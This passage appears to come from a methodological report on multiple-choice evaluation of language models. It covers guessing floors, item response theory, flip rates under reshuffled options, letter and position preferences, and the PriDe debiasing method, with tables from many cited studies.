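$$p = k + \frac{1-k-b}{m}$$

Suppose a model has learned the correct answers to 30% of four-option items and wrong answers to 20%, and guesses on the other half. It scores 42.5%, and the correction for guessing puts the known share at 23%, which is too low. Accuracy falls below chance when the model has learned more than three times as many wrong answers as correct ones. Rewording the questions may not change any of the learned wrong answers, whereas a model that was guessing would get about a quarter of those items right on a fresh attempt.

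Some perturbations are designed to push scores far below chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option in each MMLU item with "None of the other answers", making that the correct choice. Gemma-7B fell from 49% to 7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would have given about 25%, and luck cannot explain a gap that large on 13,346 items. The models systematically avoided the new option, perhaps because it is seldom correct in ordinary exams. Song and Park found the same pattern when they replaced correct MMLU answers with "No Answer", and the small models they tested averaged 17.1%.

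For Gemma-7B, the correction gives a known share of −24%, which is impossible. A value too far below zero to be explained by chance means the know-or-guess model does not fit. After ruling out a scoring error, the evaluator should look for something that makes the language model favor wrong options.

### Giving each item its own floor

Educational testing has a more flexible alternative to a single floor for the whole test. Item response theory estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the properties of each item. Its three-parameter model, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applies it to language models, gives the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly as

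$$P_{ij} = c_j + (1 - c_j)\,\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The guessing parameter $c_j$ is the probability that even a very weak model answers correctly. The formula has the same form as the know-or-guess model, with $c_j$ in place of $1/m$ and the logistic term in place of $k$. An item whose options make the answer easy to guess can have a $c_j$ of 0.5, while an item with a wrong option that weak models tend to choose can have a $c_j$ near zero.

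Fitting these parameters requires a table of right and wrong answers from many models on the same items. A subject with 100 items has 300 item parameters, plus one ability for each model, but two of an evaluator's own runs give only 200 right-or-wrong marks. The table must also include weak models, because strong models' answers provide little information about the floor. It can also help find wrong answer keys. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, recommend removing erroneous items with negative discrimination, which weaker models answer correctly more often than stronger ones.

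*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) warns that for language models the guessing parameter may reflect memorized answers, answering habits or the prompt setup as well as guessing. Including the parameter consistently improved the estimates on TruthfulQA, but not on every benchmark. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) also found no consistent pattern as it added parameters. When comparing two prompts on one model, it is usually more practical to measure a few floors directly.

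### Marking subjects that cannot be told from chance

The evaluator should compute three floors for each subject. The uniform floor is the average of $1/m$ over the items. The best-single-letter floor is the share of items that have the most common correct letter. Both need only the answer key. The options-only floor is the same model's score with the questions removed. The evaluator should measure it with the same readout and, ideally, several option orders, as Ovcharov did.

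The binomial formula then gives the probability of reaching the observed score from each floor, with the floor in place of $1/m$. Suppose the subject in the running example has D as the correct answer on 30 items and the model scores 33% without the questions:

| Floor | Value | Probability of 30% or more | Probability of 38% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Best single letter | 30% | 54% | 5.3% |
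| Options only | 33% | 77% | 17% |

The test is conservative for the second floor, because a model that always chose D would score exactly 30%, with no luck involved. The options-only floor is estimated from 100 items, so its probabilities are approximate.

A reasonable rule is to mark a subject when the probability from its highest floor is above 5%. An evaluator checking all 57 MMLU subjects will need a stricter limit. The 5% rule marks both scores here, although 38% looked well above chance when compared only with 25%.

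A model may still know something about a marked subject. It may have recognized the correct options from its own knowledge, as GPT-5.6 probably did on the Ukrainian exam, and 100 items are too few to detect a small amount of knowledge reliably. But the accuracies alone can't show that the model answered the questions in that subject better under one prompt than under the other.

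## Reshuffling the options, subject by subject

An evaluator can learn more about guessing by asking the same questions again with the options in a different order. A model should choose an answer it knows wherever it appears, but will often choose a different option when it is guessing. Several studies have found that reshuffling lowers scores much more for some models and subjects than for others. Guessing alone would produce much of that pattern, and the evaluator can calculate how much.

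### Items answered correctly twice

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on the original MMLU and on two versions in which they had shuffled the contents of the options and left the letters A to D in place. Their metric is the share of items that a model answers correctly in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles:

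$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} V_0^i\,V_j^i$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $V_0^i$ is 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly in the original order and 0 if not, and $V_j^i$ is defined the same way for shuffle $j$.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 80.3% on the original test and 75.3% on this metric. Gemma-7B-Instruct fell from 51.7% to 38.0%. The drops were larger on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics, which make up over 15% of MMLU. On these subjects, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 72.1% to 64.5% and Gemma-7B-Instruct from 38.9% to 22.2%. Gupta and colleagues concluded that accuracy there has serious robustness problems.

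However, the metric cannot exceed the original accuracy, because an item counts only if the model got it right in the original order. Any guessing therefore produces a drop. A model could score the same on the original and shuffled tests and still lose points on the metric, because its lucky guesses would fall on different items.

Under the know-or-guess model, a guesser gets a four-option item right twice with probability 1/16. The expected value of the metric is

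$$k + \frac{1-k}{16} = p - \frac{1-p}{4}$$

where $k$ is the known share estimated from the original accuracy $p$. In other words, guessing alone should cost a model a quarter of its error rate. The table compares this prediction, calculated here from the original accuracies, with what Gupta and colleagues observed. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All: original | All: predicted | All: observed | Problem-solving: original | Problem-solving: predicted | Problem-solving: observed |
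|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 65.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.9 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 68.7 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| Yi-34B | 75.8 | 69.8 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 52.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 70.6 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 56.9 | 46.1 | 43.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.4 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 57.0 | 46.3 | 43.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0 | 61.3 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
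| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.3 | 49.1 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 26.9 | 24.3 |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7 | 39.6 | 38.0 | 38.9 | 23.6 | 22.2 |

Averaged over the ten models, the drop was 9.9 points on all of MMLU and 13.5 points on problem-solving subjects. The drops expected from guessing are 8.1 and 11.1 points, so guessing accounts for about four fifths of the drop in each case. It also accounts for most of the difference between the two drops, because the models' accuracy on problem-solving subjects is closer to chance.

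Gupta and colleagues also express each drop as a percentage of the original score, which makes weak models look especially fragile. Gemma-7B-Instruct lost 42.9% of its problem-solving score and Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 10.5%. If guessing explained the drops, the expected losses would be 39% and 10%.

No model did better than guessing predicted, and the largest shortfall was 4.1 points, for Yi-34B on problem-solving subjects. On a test as large as MMLU, luck would usually move the gap between a model's overall result and the prediction by only about 0.3 points, so eight of the ten models lost more than guessing explains. The paper's finding that Llama-3-8B-Instruct held up better than the larger Mixtral models and Llama-2-70B still holds after correcting for guessing. Its overall result matches the prediction exactly, while theirs fall two to three points short.

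The paper's sharpest drop is in moral scenarios, where Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 31.4% to 7.1%. The formula predicts about 14%, because it treats the 6.4 points above chance as a sign of knowledge. But a model that had no usable knowledge of the subject and scored 31.4% through luck or a letter preference would get about a quarter of those items right again after a random shuffle. That would give it 7.9%, close to the observed 7.1%.

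### Computing a flip rate

The metric above ignores items that the model got wrong in the original order. A flip rate uses every item and measures only whether the chosen content changed. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, presented each item in all its cyclic rotations. Each rotation moves every option along by one letter and the last back to A, so an item with four options has four orderings. They matched each chosen letter to the option it stood for, and counted an item as flipped unless the model chose the same content every time.

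Here is how that works for the MMLU item that asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The model's choices are invented.

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 76 | 22 | 23 | B | 76 |
| 1 | 23 | 75 | 76 | 22 | C | 76 |
| 2 | 22 | 23 | 75 | 76 | C | 75 |
| 3 | 76 | 22 | 23 | 75 | A | 76 |

The model was right in three of the four rotations, but the item counts as a flip because the third choice was wrong. The model also changed letters between rotations 0 and 1, but that was not a flip because both letters stood for 76. A model that chose B every time would have flipped, because B stood for a different option in each rotation.

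Other papers define flips differently. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) uses a pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. In the example, three of the six pairs differ, so the item scores 50% by that measure but counts as a full flip under the other definition. Published flip rates are comparable only if they use the same definition and number of orders.

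For a model that picks at random among $m$ options in each of $r$ orders, the probability of at least two different choices is $1 - m^{1-r}$. With four options and four orders, that is 63/64. A model that knows a share $k$ of the items should therefore have a flip rate of

$$(1-k)\left(1 - \frac{1}{m^{\,r-1}}\right) = (1-k)\,\frac{63}{64}$$

A preference for one letter would barely change this figure. If the model always chose A on the items it did not know, it would flip on all of them instead of 63 in 64.

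Hanna and Feng tested four small models, two commercial and two open, on 20 items from each MMLU subject (1,140 in total) and on the 1,172 items of ARC-Challenge. In the direct-answering condition, the prompt asked for only a letter. The predictions below are this report's own calculations, based on each model's accuracy with the options in their original order.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate | 95% interval for the observed rate |
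|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 18.0% to 22.6% |
| MMLU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.4% | 22.5% | 20.1% to 25.0% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 33.7% | 31.2% | 28.5% to 34.0% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 53.7% | 54.7% | 51.8% to 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | GPT-4.1 mini | 95.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 4.7% to 7.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.5% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.0% |
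| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 12.2% to 16.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% | 29.9% | 30.0% | 27.3% to 32.6% |

A flip rate of 55% is about what a model with 59% accuracy would show if it guessed on every question it did not know. Seven of the eight predictions fall inside the interval around the observed rate. The exception is GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, which flipped less than predicted.

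The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU depends on how the evaluator treats unreadable answers. In the original order, 35 of its replies had no readable choice, and counting them as wrong gives an accuracy of 84.5%. Counting only the readable replies gives 87.2%, which lowers the predicted flip rate to 16.9%, well below the observed 22.5%. The lower prediction is probably fairer, because Hanna and Feng computed flips from readable choices. They also warn that hosted models can give different answers to identical requests, so some flips may be unrelated to the order.

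### What a good fit can hide

The know-or-guess model can correctly predict how many items a language model loses when the options are reshuffled, even if it is wrong about the individual items. A language model that guesses afresh between two remaining options in each order loses more items than the know-or-guess model predicts for the same accuracy. False beliefs can offset those losses, because an item that gets the same wrong answer in every order was never correct and so can't be lost.

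These three invented models all score 60% on 100 four-option items:

| How the model answers | Correct in both of two orders | Flip rate over four orders |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 46.7, guesses on 53.3 | 50% | 52.5% |
| Knows 40, is down to two options on 40, is always wrong on 20 | 50% | 35% |
| Knows 30, is down to two options on 60, is always wrong on 10 | 45% | 52.5% |

The second model passes the first test perfectly and the third model passes the second test perfectly, although neither ever guesses among all four options. Computing both measures from the same runs would identify both models.

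Partial knowledge could also explain why no model in the study by Gupta and colleagues did better than predicted. If a model's chance of getting an item right is never below one in four, the drop for a given accuracy is smallest when the model either knows each answer or guesses at random, and partial knowledge makes it larger. For example, a model that has narrowed every item to two options scores 50% and gets 25% right both times, while the formula predicts 37.5%.

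There is direct evidence for both partial knowledge and stable wrong answers. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured flips under a single shuffle in models that return a choice immediately, without writing any text. With one shuffle, the guessing prediction is simply the error rate, whatever the number of options. Their results on MMLU-Pro fall well below it:

| Model | Error rate, which is also the predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate |
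|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.9% | 31.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.2% | 27.7% |
| Mercury Decide | 36.5% | 22.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 18.2% | 7.7% |

GPT-6 Luna was wrong on 38.2% of the items in the original order but changed its answer on only 27.7% after the options were reshuffled. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer twice on at least 10.5% of the items. Jev 1.13, a commercial model built for quick decisions, must also have repeated wrong answers, and these make up more than half of its errors.

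*Maya a1* (2026) found a similar pattern in another decision model. The untuned version was 78.6% accurate on items that never flipped, so about a fifth of its stable answers were wrong. A know-or-guess model would hardly ever be both stable and wrong. Accuracy on the items that flipped was 41.6%, which suggests partial knowledge of many of them. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports about 44% accuracy for multiple-choice items on which the model's most frequent answer changed with the order of the options.

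Huang and colleagues shuffled the options in 20-option tasks given to Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, and found that most changes of answer involved a few plausible options. They first had each model judge every option alone, so order could not matter. In at least 90% of the changes on each task, the old answer, the new one or both were among the model's top three. Qwen3-8B changed over a third of its answers when its top option had less than 80% of the probability, but only 7% when it had 99.9% or more. Surprisingly, rearranging only the options outside the top three changed about as many answers as rearranging the top three themselves.

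Which wrong option a model chooses also carries information about its ability. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 items in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*. Accounting for which wrong option a language model preferred roughly doubled the information each item gave about that model's ability. It would have added no information if the models had picked wrong options at random.

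A wrong answer can also look stable because nobody changed the order of the options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA cases for every person who ran the test. Yet when the options were shuffled, its most frequent choice kept the same content in only 56% of cases. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented items to Jev in eight orders. Across those orders, the model failed 1,079 questions at least once and chose 1,676 different wrong options on them, so many of its errors moved from one wrong option to another.

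Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, fitted know-or-guess models to the answers of 24 language models on 500 MMLU items, each asked with its options in four rotations. The version with uniform guessing could reproduce how strongly overall skill shaped the results in the original order, but not when an item counted only if the language model got it right in all four rotations. A related version let a letter preference influence every answer. For 21 of the 24 language models, it predicted fewer items right in all four rotations than the model actually got.

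Counting only items that a model gets right in all four rotations removes almost all lucky guesses, because a uniform guesser succeeds with probability 1/256. The result is close to the share of items the model knows, but it is stricter than ordinary accuracy because it also excludes partly known items. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, go further and require a correct answer to every altered version of an item. GPT-4o lost at least ten points under that rule. Some of their versions also add "none of the above" or leave only two options, so the loss does not measure sensitivity to order alone.

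### When the original order matters

If we explain a score change by guessing or partial knowledge, we assume that the order of the options doesn't affect a question's difficulty. But MMLU's published order may be easier than a random one. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of the dataset had its options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Researchers who study human exams recommend a logical order because a random one may make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Gupta and colleagues name four subjects as strongly affected by reshuffling, and three of them (high school physics, abstract algebra and college mathematics) have many numerical options.

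They did not test whether breaking the logical order caused the losses, and they give no rule for judging options that have no natural order. An evaluator could test this by reversing the options of numerical items. Changing 0, 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1, 0 moves every option to a new letter but keeps the sequence logical. If models lose accuracy under random shuffles but not under reversal, the logical order was probably helping them. Cyclic rotation is less suitable because an order such as 3, 0, 1, 2 breaks the sequence.

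A model may also have seen the published items during training, with the options in the same order. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) flagged MMLU items that might have leaked into training data and removed them. Qwen-7B's accuracy on anatomy then fell by 35.4%. But the remaining items may have been harder as well as less familiar, and the flagging was unreliable in some subjects. It flagged the most items in moral scenarios, probably because questions in that subject reuse the same options.

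Both effects would raise accuracy in the published order above the average for shuffled orders, whereas guessing would leave the two equal. The evaluator should therefore report plain accuracy for every order. It also helps to compare two shuffled versions, because if the residual disappears without the published order, something about that order caused it.

Some items stop making sense when the options move. "All of the above" refers to nothing if it comes first, and "both A and B" may describe different options after a shuffle, which can make the answer key wrong. Hanna and Feng found options of this kind in 78 of their 1,140 MMLU items, or 6.8%. Such an option was the correct answer in 41 items, and in 37 of those it was originally option D. GPT-4.1 mini got 75.6% of the 78 items right in the original order. If shuffling made a third of those correct answers wrong, the model's score over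 the whole test would fall by about 1.7 points, a sizeable part of the residual in the earlier study. The effect may be smaller, since Ali's main counts did not change when he removed 23 such items from his 500.

### Building a table for each subject

For a subject-level table, the evaluator should run every item in all four rotations of its options, with the same prompt and readout. Using two orders takes half as many runs but misses many unstable items. In *Maya a1*, two random orders revealed only 56% of the unstable items with five options, while four revealed 92%. Before computing anything, the evaluator should set aside items whose options refer to one another, and report how many there were and how many answers were unreadable.

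Next, the evaluator averages each subject's accuracy over the four rotations, converts the average into a known share, and uses that share to predict a flip rate. For a subject of 100 items where the model knows 40%, a prediction based on one rotation has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points from luck alone. Averaging over all four reduces it to 2.2 points.

The finished table might look like this, with invented results for three subjects of 100 items each:

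| Subject | Mean accuracy | Predicted flip rate | Observed flip rate | Difference | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 19.7% | 21% | +1.3 | ±3 |
| Q | 45% | 72.2% | 70% | −2.2 | ±5 |
| R | 70% | 39.4% | 58% | +18.6 | ±4 |

Subject Q has by far the highest flip rate, but it has about as many flips as guessing would produce at 45% accuracy. Without that prediction, a table would make Q look the most sensitive to order. Subject R is the one that needs an explanation, because the model changed its answer on about 19 more items than expected. The evaluator can read the items that flipped and check whether they have numerical options or several options close in meaning.

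The margins account only for luck under the know-or-guess model, and they apply to a subject chosen in advance. Picking the largest of the 57 differences afterwards would exaggerate that difference. For a subject near chance, the predicted flip rate is already close to 98%, so the table cannot show extra sensitivity even if it exists. If a subject's guessing floor is above 25%, the evaluator should calculate the known share from that floor rather than from 25%.

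The same table works for the metric of Gupta and colleagues, where the predicted score is the original accuracy minus a quarter of the error rate. The comparison is much noisier for a single subject. With 100 items and 55% accuracy, the difference between the observed and predicted scores has a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, even if the model either knows each answer or guesses. A difference of 4 points, the largest in the ten-model study, would therefore be unremarkable in one small subject.

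## Measuring a preference for answer letters

A flip rate measures the share of items on which a model changes its answer, but not which letters it switches to. The new answers may be spread evenly across A, B, C and D, or be mostly one letter. If they favour one letter, the score depends on how often that letter is correct.

In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system scored 84% on 50 multiple-choice questions, but it chose D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B eight times each. It might have favoured the letter D or the last option in the list. D was always last, so results from a single ordering could not show which.

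### The letter or its position

An evaluator can separate the two by keeping the options in place and shuffling the letters in front of them. Here is the item about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with its labels shuffled:

| Position | Label | Option |
|---|---|---|
| First | B | 75 |
| Second | D | 76 |
| Third | A | 22 |
| Fourth | C | 23 |

A model that is guessing and prefers the symbol "A" would now choose 22, while one that prefers the first position would choose 75 and answer B. Replacing the letters with 1, 2, 3 and 4 is a weaker test, because a model may also prefer the symbol "1".

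Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, ran tests of this kind. They measured letter preference by computing accuracy separately for the items whose correct answer is A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of those accuracies:

$$\text{RStd} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(R_j - \bar{R}\right)^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options, $R_j$ is the accuracy on items whose correct answer is letter $j$, and $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the $R_j$. Counting the letters chosen would be simpler but would not isolate a preference, because even a perfect model chooses D more often if D is correct more often.

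On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo had an RStd of 5.5 points with ordinary labels and 5.1 with shuffled ones. When the researchers removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that the preference came mainly from the letters. But removing the labels also changes how the answer is read from the model, so the shuffled labels are the cleaner evidence. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, still showed a clear position preference without labels.

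Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, also found a preference for the letter itself. They removed the question, filled all four options with the word "choice" and averaged over all 24 orders of the letters. Every model they tested favoured A, regardless of its position.

Other studies suggest that the preference is for an option's position. Ovcharov relabelled legal exam options with Cyrillic letters and with digits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9% to 10% of the time when it could not see the question. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing between images picked the first one in 52% of calls, against 28% expected by chance, even with arbitrary codes as labels. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, changed labels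 and order separately for a Llama model they had trained to ignore both. Changing the order affected its answers more than changing the labels did, especially when it was judging which of two responses was better.

Which of the two matters more therefore depends on the model and the task. The distinction usually doesn't matter for judging a score change, because moving the options under fixed letters tests both at once.

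### Moving every correct answer to one letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU item. The last column is the standard deviation of the four accuracies before it, calculated for this report.

| Model | Original | All A | All B | All C | All D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 9.7 points |
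| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 12.8 points |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% | 4.8 points |

LLaMA-30B trailed GPT-3.5-turbo by 14 points on the original test but beat it when every correct answer was A.

### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

The same paper introduced PriDe, a method for removing a letter preference after the fact. It assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is the product of two things, a fixed preference $\pi_i$ for letter $i$ and a belief $b$ about the option standing there:

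$$P(i) \propto \pi_i \cdot b(\text{option at } i)$$

If an item is shown in all $K$ rotations, every letter holds every option once. Adding up the logarithms of a letter's probabilities over the rotations then gives $K \log \pi_i$ plus a sum over the beliefs, and that second sum is the same for every letter. The preference is therefore

$$\pi_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\log P_s(i)\right)$$

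where $P_s(i)$ is the probability of letter $i$ in rotation $s$. PriDe estimates this on a small sample, such as 5% of the items, and averages the results. For the other items it needs only the original order, and divides each letter's probability by the estimated preference. It never uses the answer key.

Suppose the estimated preference is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each other letter. If the model gives A to D probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10 on an item, dividing each probability by the preference for its letter gives 1.00, 1.75, 0.75 and 0.50, and the answer changes from A to B. If the model had given A 0.85, A would remain the answer. Dividing by a moderate preference changes only close decisions, and the researchers found that the answers PriDe changed were usually ones in which the model had little confidence.

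### Two behaviours behind one number

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) showed that an uneven spread of letters combines two behaviours. If a model answers every item in all $K$ rotations, it chooses the same content each time on a stable item. That content appears under each letter once, so the model's answers to the item are spread evenly across the letters. Only items on which the model changes its choice of content can make the overall spread uneven.

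Let $F$ be the flip rate, $f_r$ the share of all answers at letter $r$, and $g_r$ the share at letter $r$ among the answers to flipping items. Then

$$f_r = (1-F)\frac{1}{K} + F g_r$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides gives

$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Every letter's deviation from an even share is $F$ times its deviation among the flipping items, so the standard deviations over the letters have the same relation:

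$$\text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g)$$

The researchers call $\text{SD}(g)$ the positional skew. Two invented models show why it helps to know both factors:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 40% | 10% |
| Answers to flipping items, A/B/C/D | 40/20/20/20 | 85/5/5/5 |
| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.346 |
| Spread of letter choices | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| All answers, A/B/C/D | 31/23/23/23 | 31/23/23/23 |

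For Model X, the skew is $\sqrt{(0.15^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2)/4} = 0.087$, and multiplying by 0.40 gives 0.035. Model Y has the same figure, although X changes its answer on four times as many items. Counting only letters would not distinguish the two models.

When each item is tested with its correct answer at every letter, RStd similarly equals the flip rate times the spread of accuracy among the items that flip. Moving every correct answer from one letter to another can therefore change accuracy by at most the flip rate, which is 10 points for Model Y and 40 for Model X.

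The identity is arithmetic and does not explain why a model changes its answer. It holds only if every option appears at every letter equally often. When four orders were drawn at random and used for all items, the product typically differed from the true spread by about a sixth.

### Flips gather on close decisions

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for 41 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. As in Hanna and Feng's results, more accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Skew was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.33.

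Part of the first correlation is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right can flip on only a few items. But with four options, this limit applies only above 75% accuracy, and the correlation below that level was still −0.88.

To distinguish flipping items from stable ones, the researchers then measured the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely letters in the original order. They reported the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipping item has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.85, and it was still 0.76 among items that a model got wrong in every order, where accuracy can't explain the difference.

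One of their example questions is what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three, it still gave "heat" 32% to 44% of the probability. The model leaned towards the right answer, but its preference for A was stronger.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in economic decisions. When models chose between two options, position affected their choice mostly when the options were close in value.

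Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, ran a more extreme test with 1,000 meaningless questions made of random words. They gave the models five solved examples, and in most runs they marked the same letter as correct in the examples and the test questions. Some models then scored above 95% by following the letter in the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and answers were written out in full, several models' scores fell close to 25%.

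When a model guesses, it often favors a particular letter. A model that cannot choose between the options based on their content still has to produce a letter, and a small preference can decide which one.

### When a letter preference changes the score

MMLU's answer key, like that of the Ukrainian judges' exam, is uneven enough to help a model that favours a more common letter. Moore and colleagues found that, averaged over MMLU's subjects, A is correct on 23.1% of items and D on 27.0%, and the differences are much larger in some subjects. GPT-2, which answered A almost every time, scored 23.1%. Benchmarks written by AI may have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), LLaMA models tended to put the correct answer at A when they wrote questions, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B.

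An uneven key could produce the whole rise from 30% to 38% in the running example. Suppose again that the model knows the same 12 items under both wordings, and that A is correct on 18 of the other 88 and D on 26. If the old wording led it to answer A on all 88, it would score 30%. If the new wording led it to answer D, it would score 38%. Averaged over four rotations, its score would be 34% under both wordings.

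Few models have a preference that extreme. If the model chose its preferred letter on 40% of the unknown items and each of the other letters on 20%, the same switch from A to D would move the score by only 1.6 points. A letter preference can explain an eight-point change only if it is very strong or the answer key is very uneven.

Prompts change which answer letters a model prefers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that LLaMA-30B avoided C when the prompt had no worked examples and favoured it when the prompt had five. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that moving MMLU's correct answers from letter to letter changed Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by up to 15 points without examples and up to 57 points with them.

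Reordering the options can also change a score when the model's preference for certain letters stays the same. Moore and colleagues built four versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that is never the correct answer. Mistral scored 27.3% when A was never correct and 51.2% when D was never correct, compared with 39.3% on the ordinary test. These effects largely cancel when correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, but because the answer key was approximately balanced, their ordinary scores were very close to the average over all four placements of the correct answer.

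A strong preference can still lower accuracy on a balanced key by overriding partial knowledge, as it did with the radiator. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compressed Qwen3-0.6B by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Its average accuracy over single orders fell from 49% to 35%, and its answers shifted heavily towards particular letters. They then combined its probabilities over four rotations, so that each option appeared at every letter. Accuracy was 48%, against 55% for the uncompressed model treated the same way, so combining the rotations removed about half of the apparent loss.

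### Strong preferences in capable models

Some capable models still strongly prefer certain answer letters, although this preference should matter less as models improve if it mostly affects uncertain answers. Ovcharov found that, with the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%. Its accuracy was 12% when the correct answer was first and 65% when it was last.

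That result fits the explanation better than it first appears to, because even a capable model has to guess when the question is hidden. But guessing doesn't always produce a letter preference, since GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost equally often in the same test.

The results from Li and colleagues are harder to set aside, because their models could see the questions. The table gives the difference in MMLU accuracy between the best and worst placement of the correct answer, without worked examples:

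| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Qwen3-235B was more sensitive than the much smaller Qwen3-8B when answering directly, so larger models are not always less sensitive. GPT-5.2 varied by only 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning, although the Chinese test had only 25 items per subject. A difference of 12 points means that at least 12% of the items changed from right to wrong or back. Those may have been the items the model was unsure about, but the study did not check this.

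Some of the newest models show very little preference for particular answer letters. Ok and colleagues ran three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU items and found skews of only 0.01 to 0.03. GPT-6 Luna still changed its answer on 34% of items, so a letter preference can't explain its unstable answers. Much of that instability also appeared when the researchers repeated the questions with the options in the same order.

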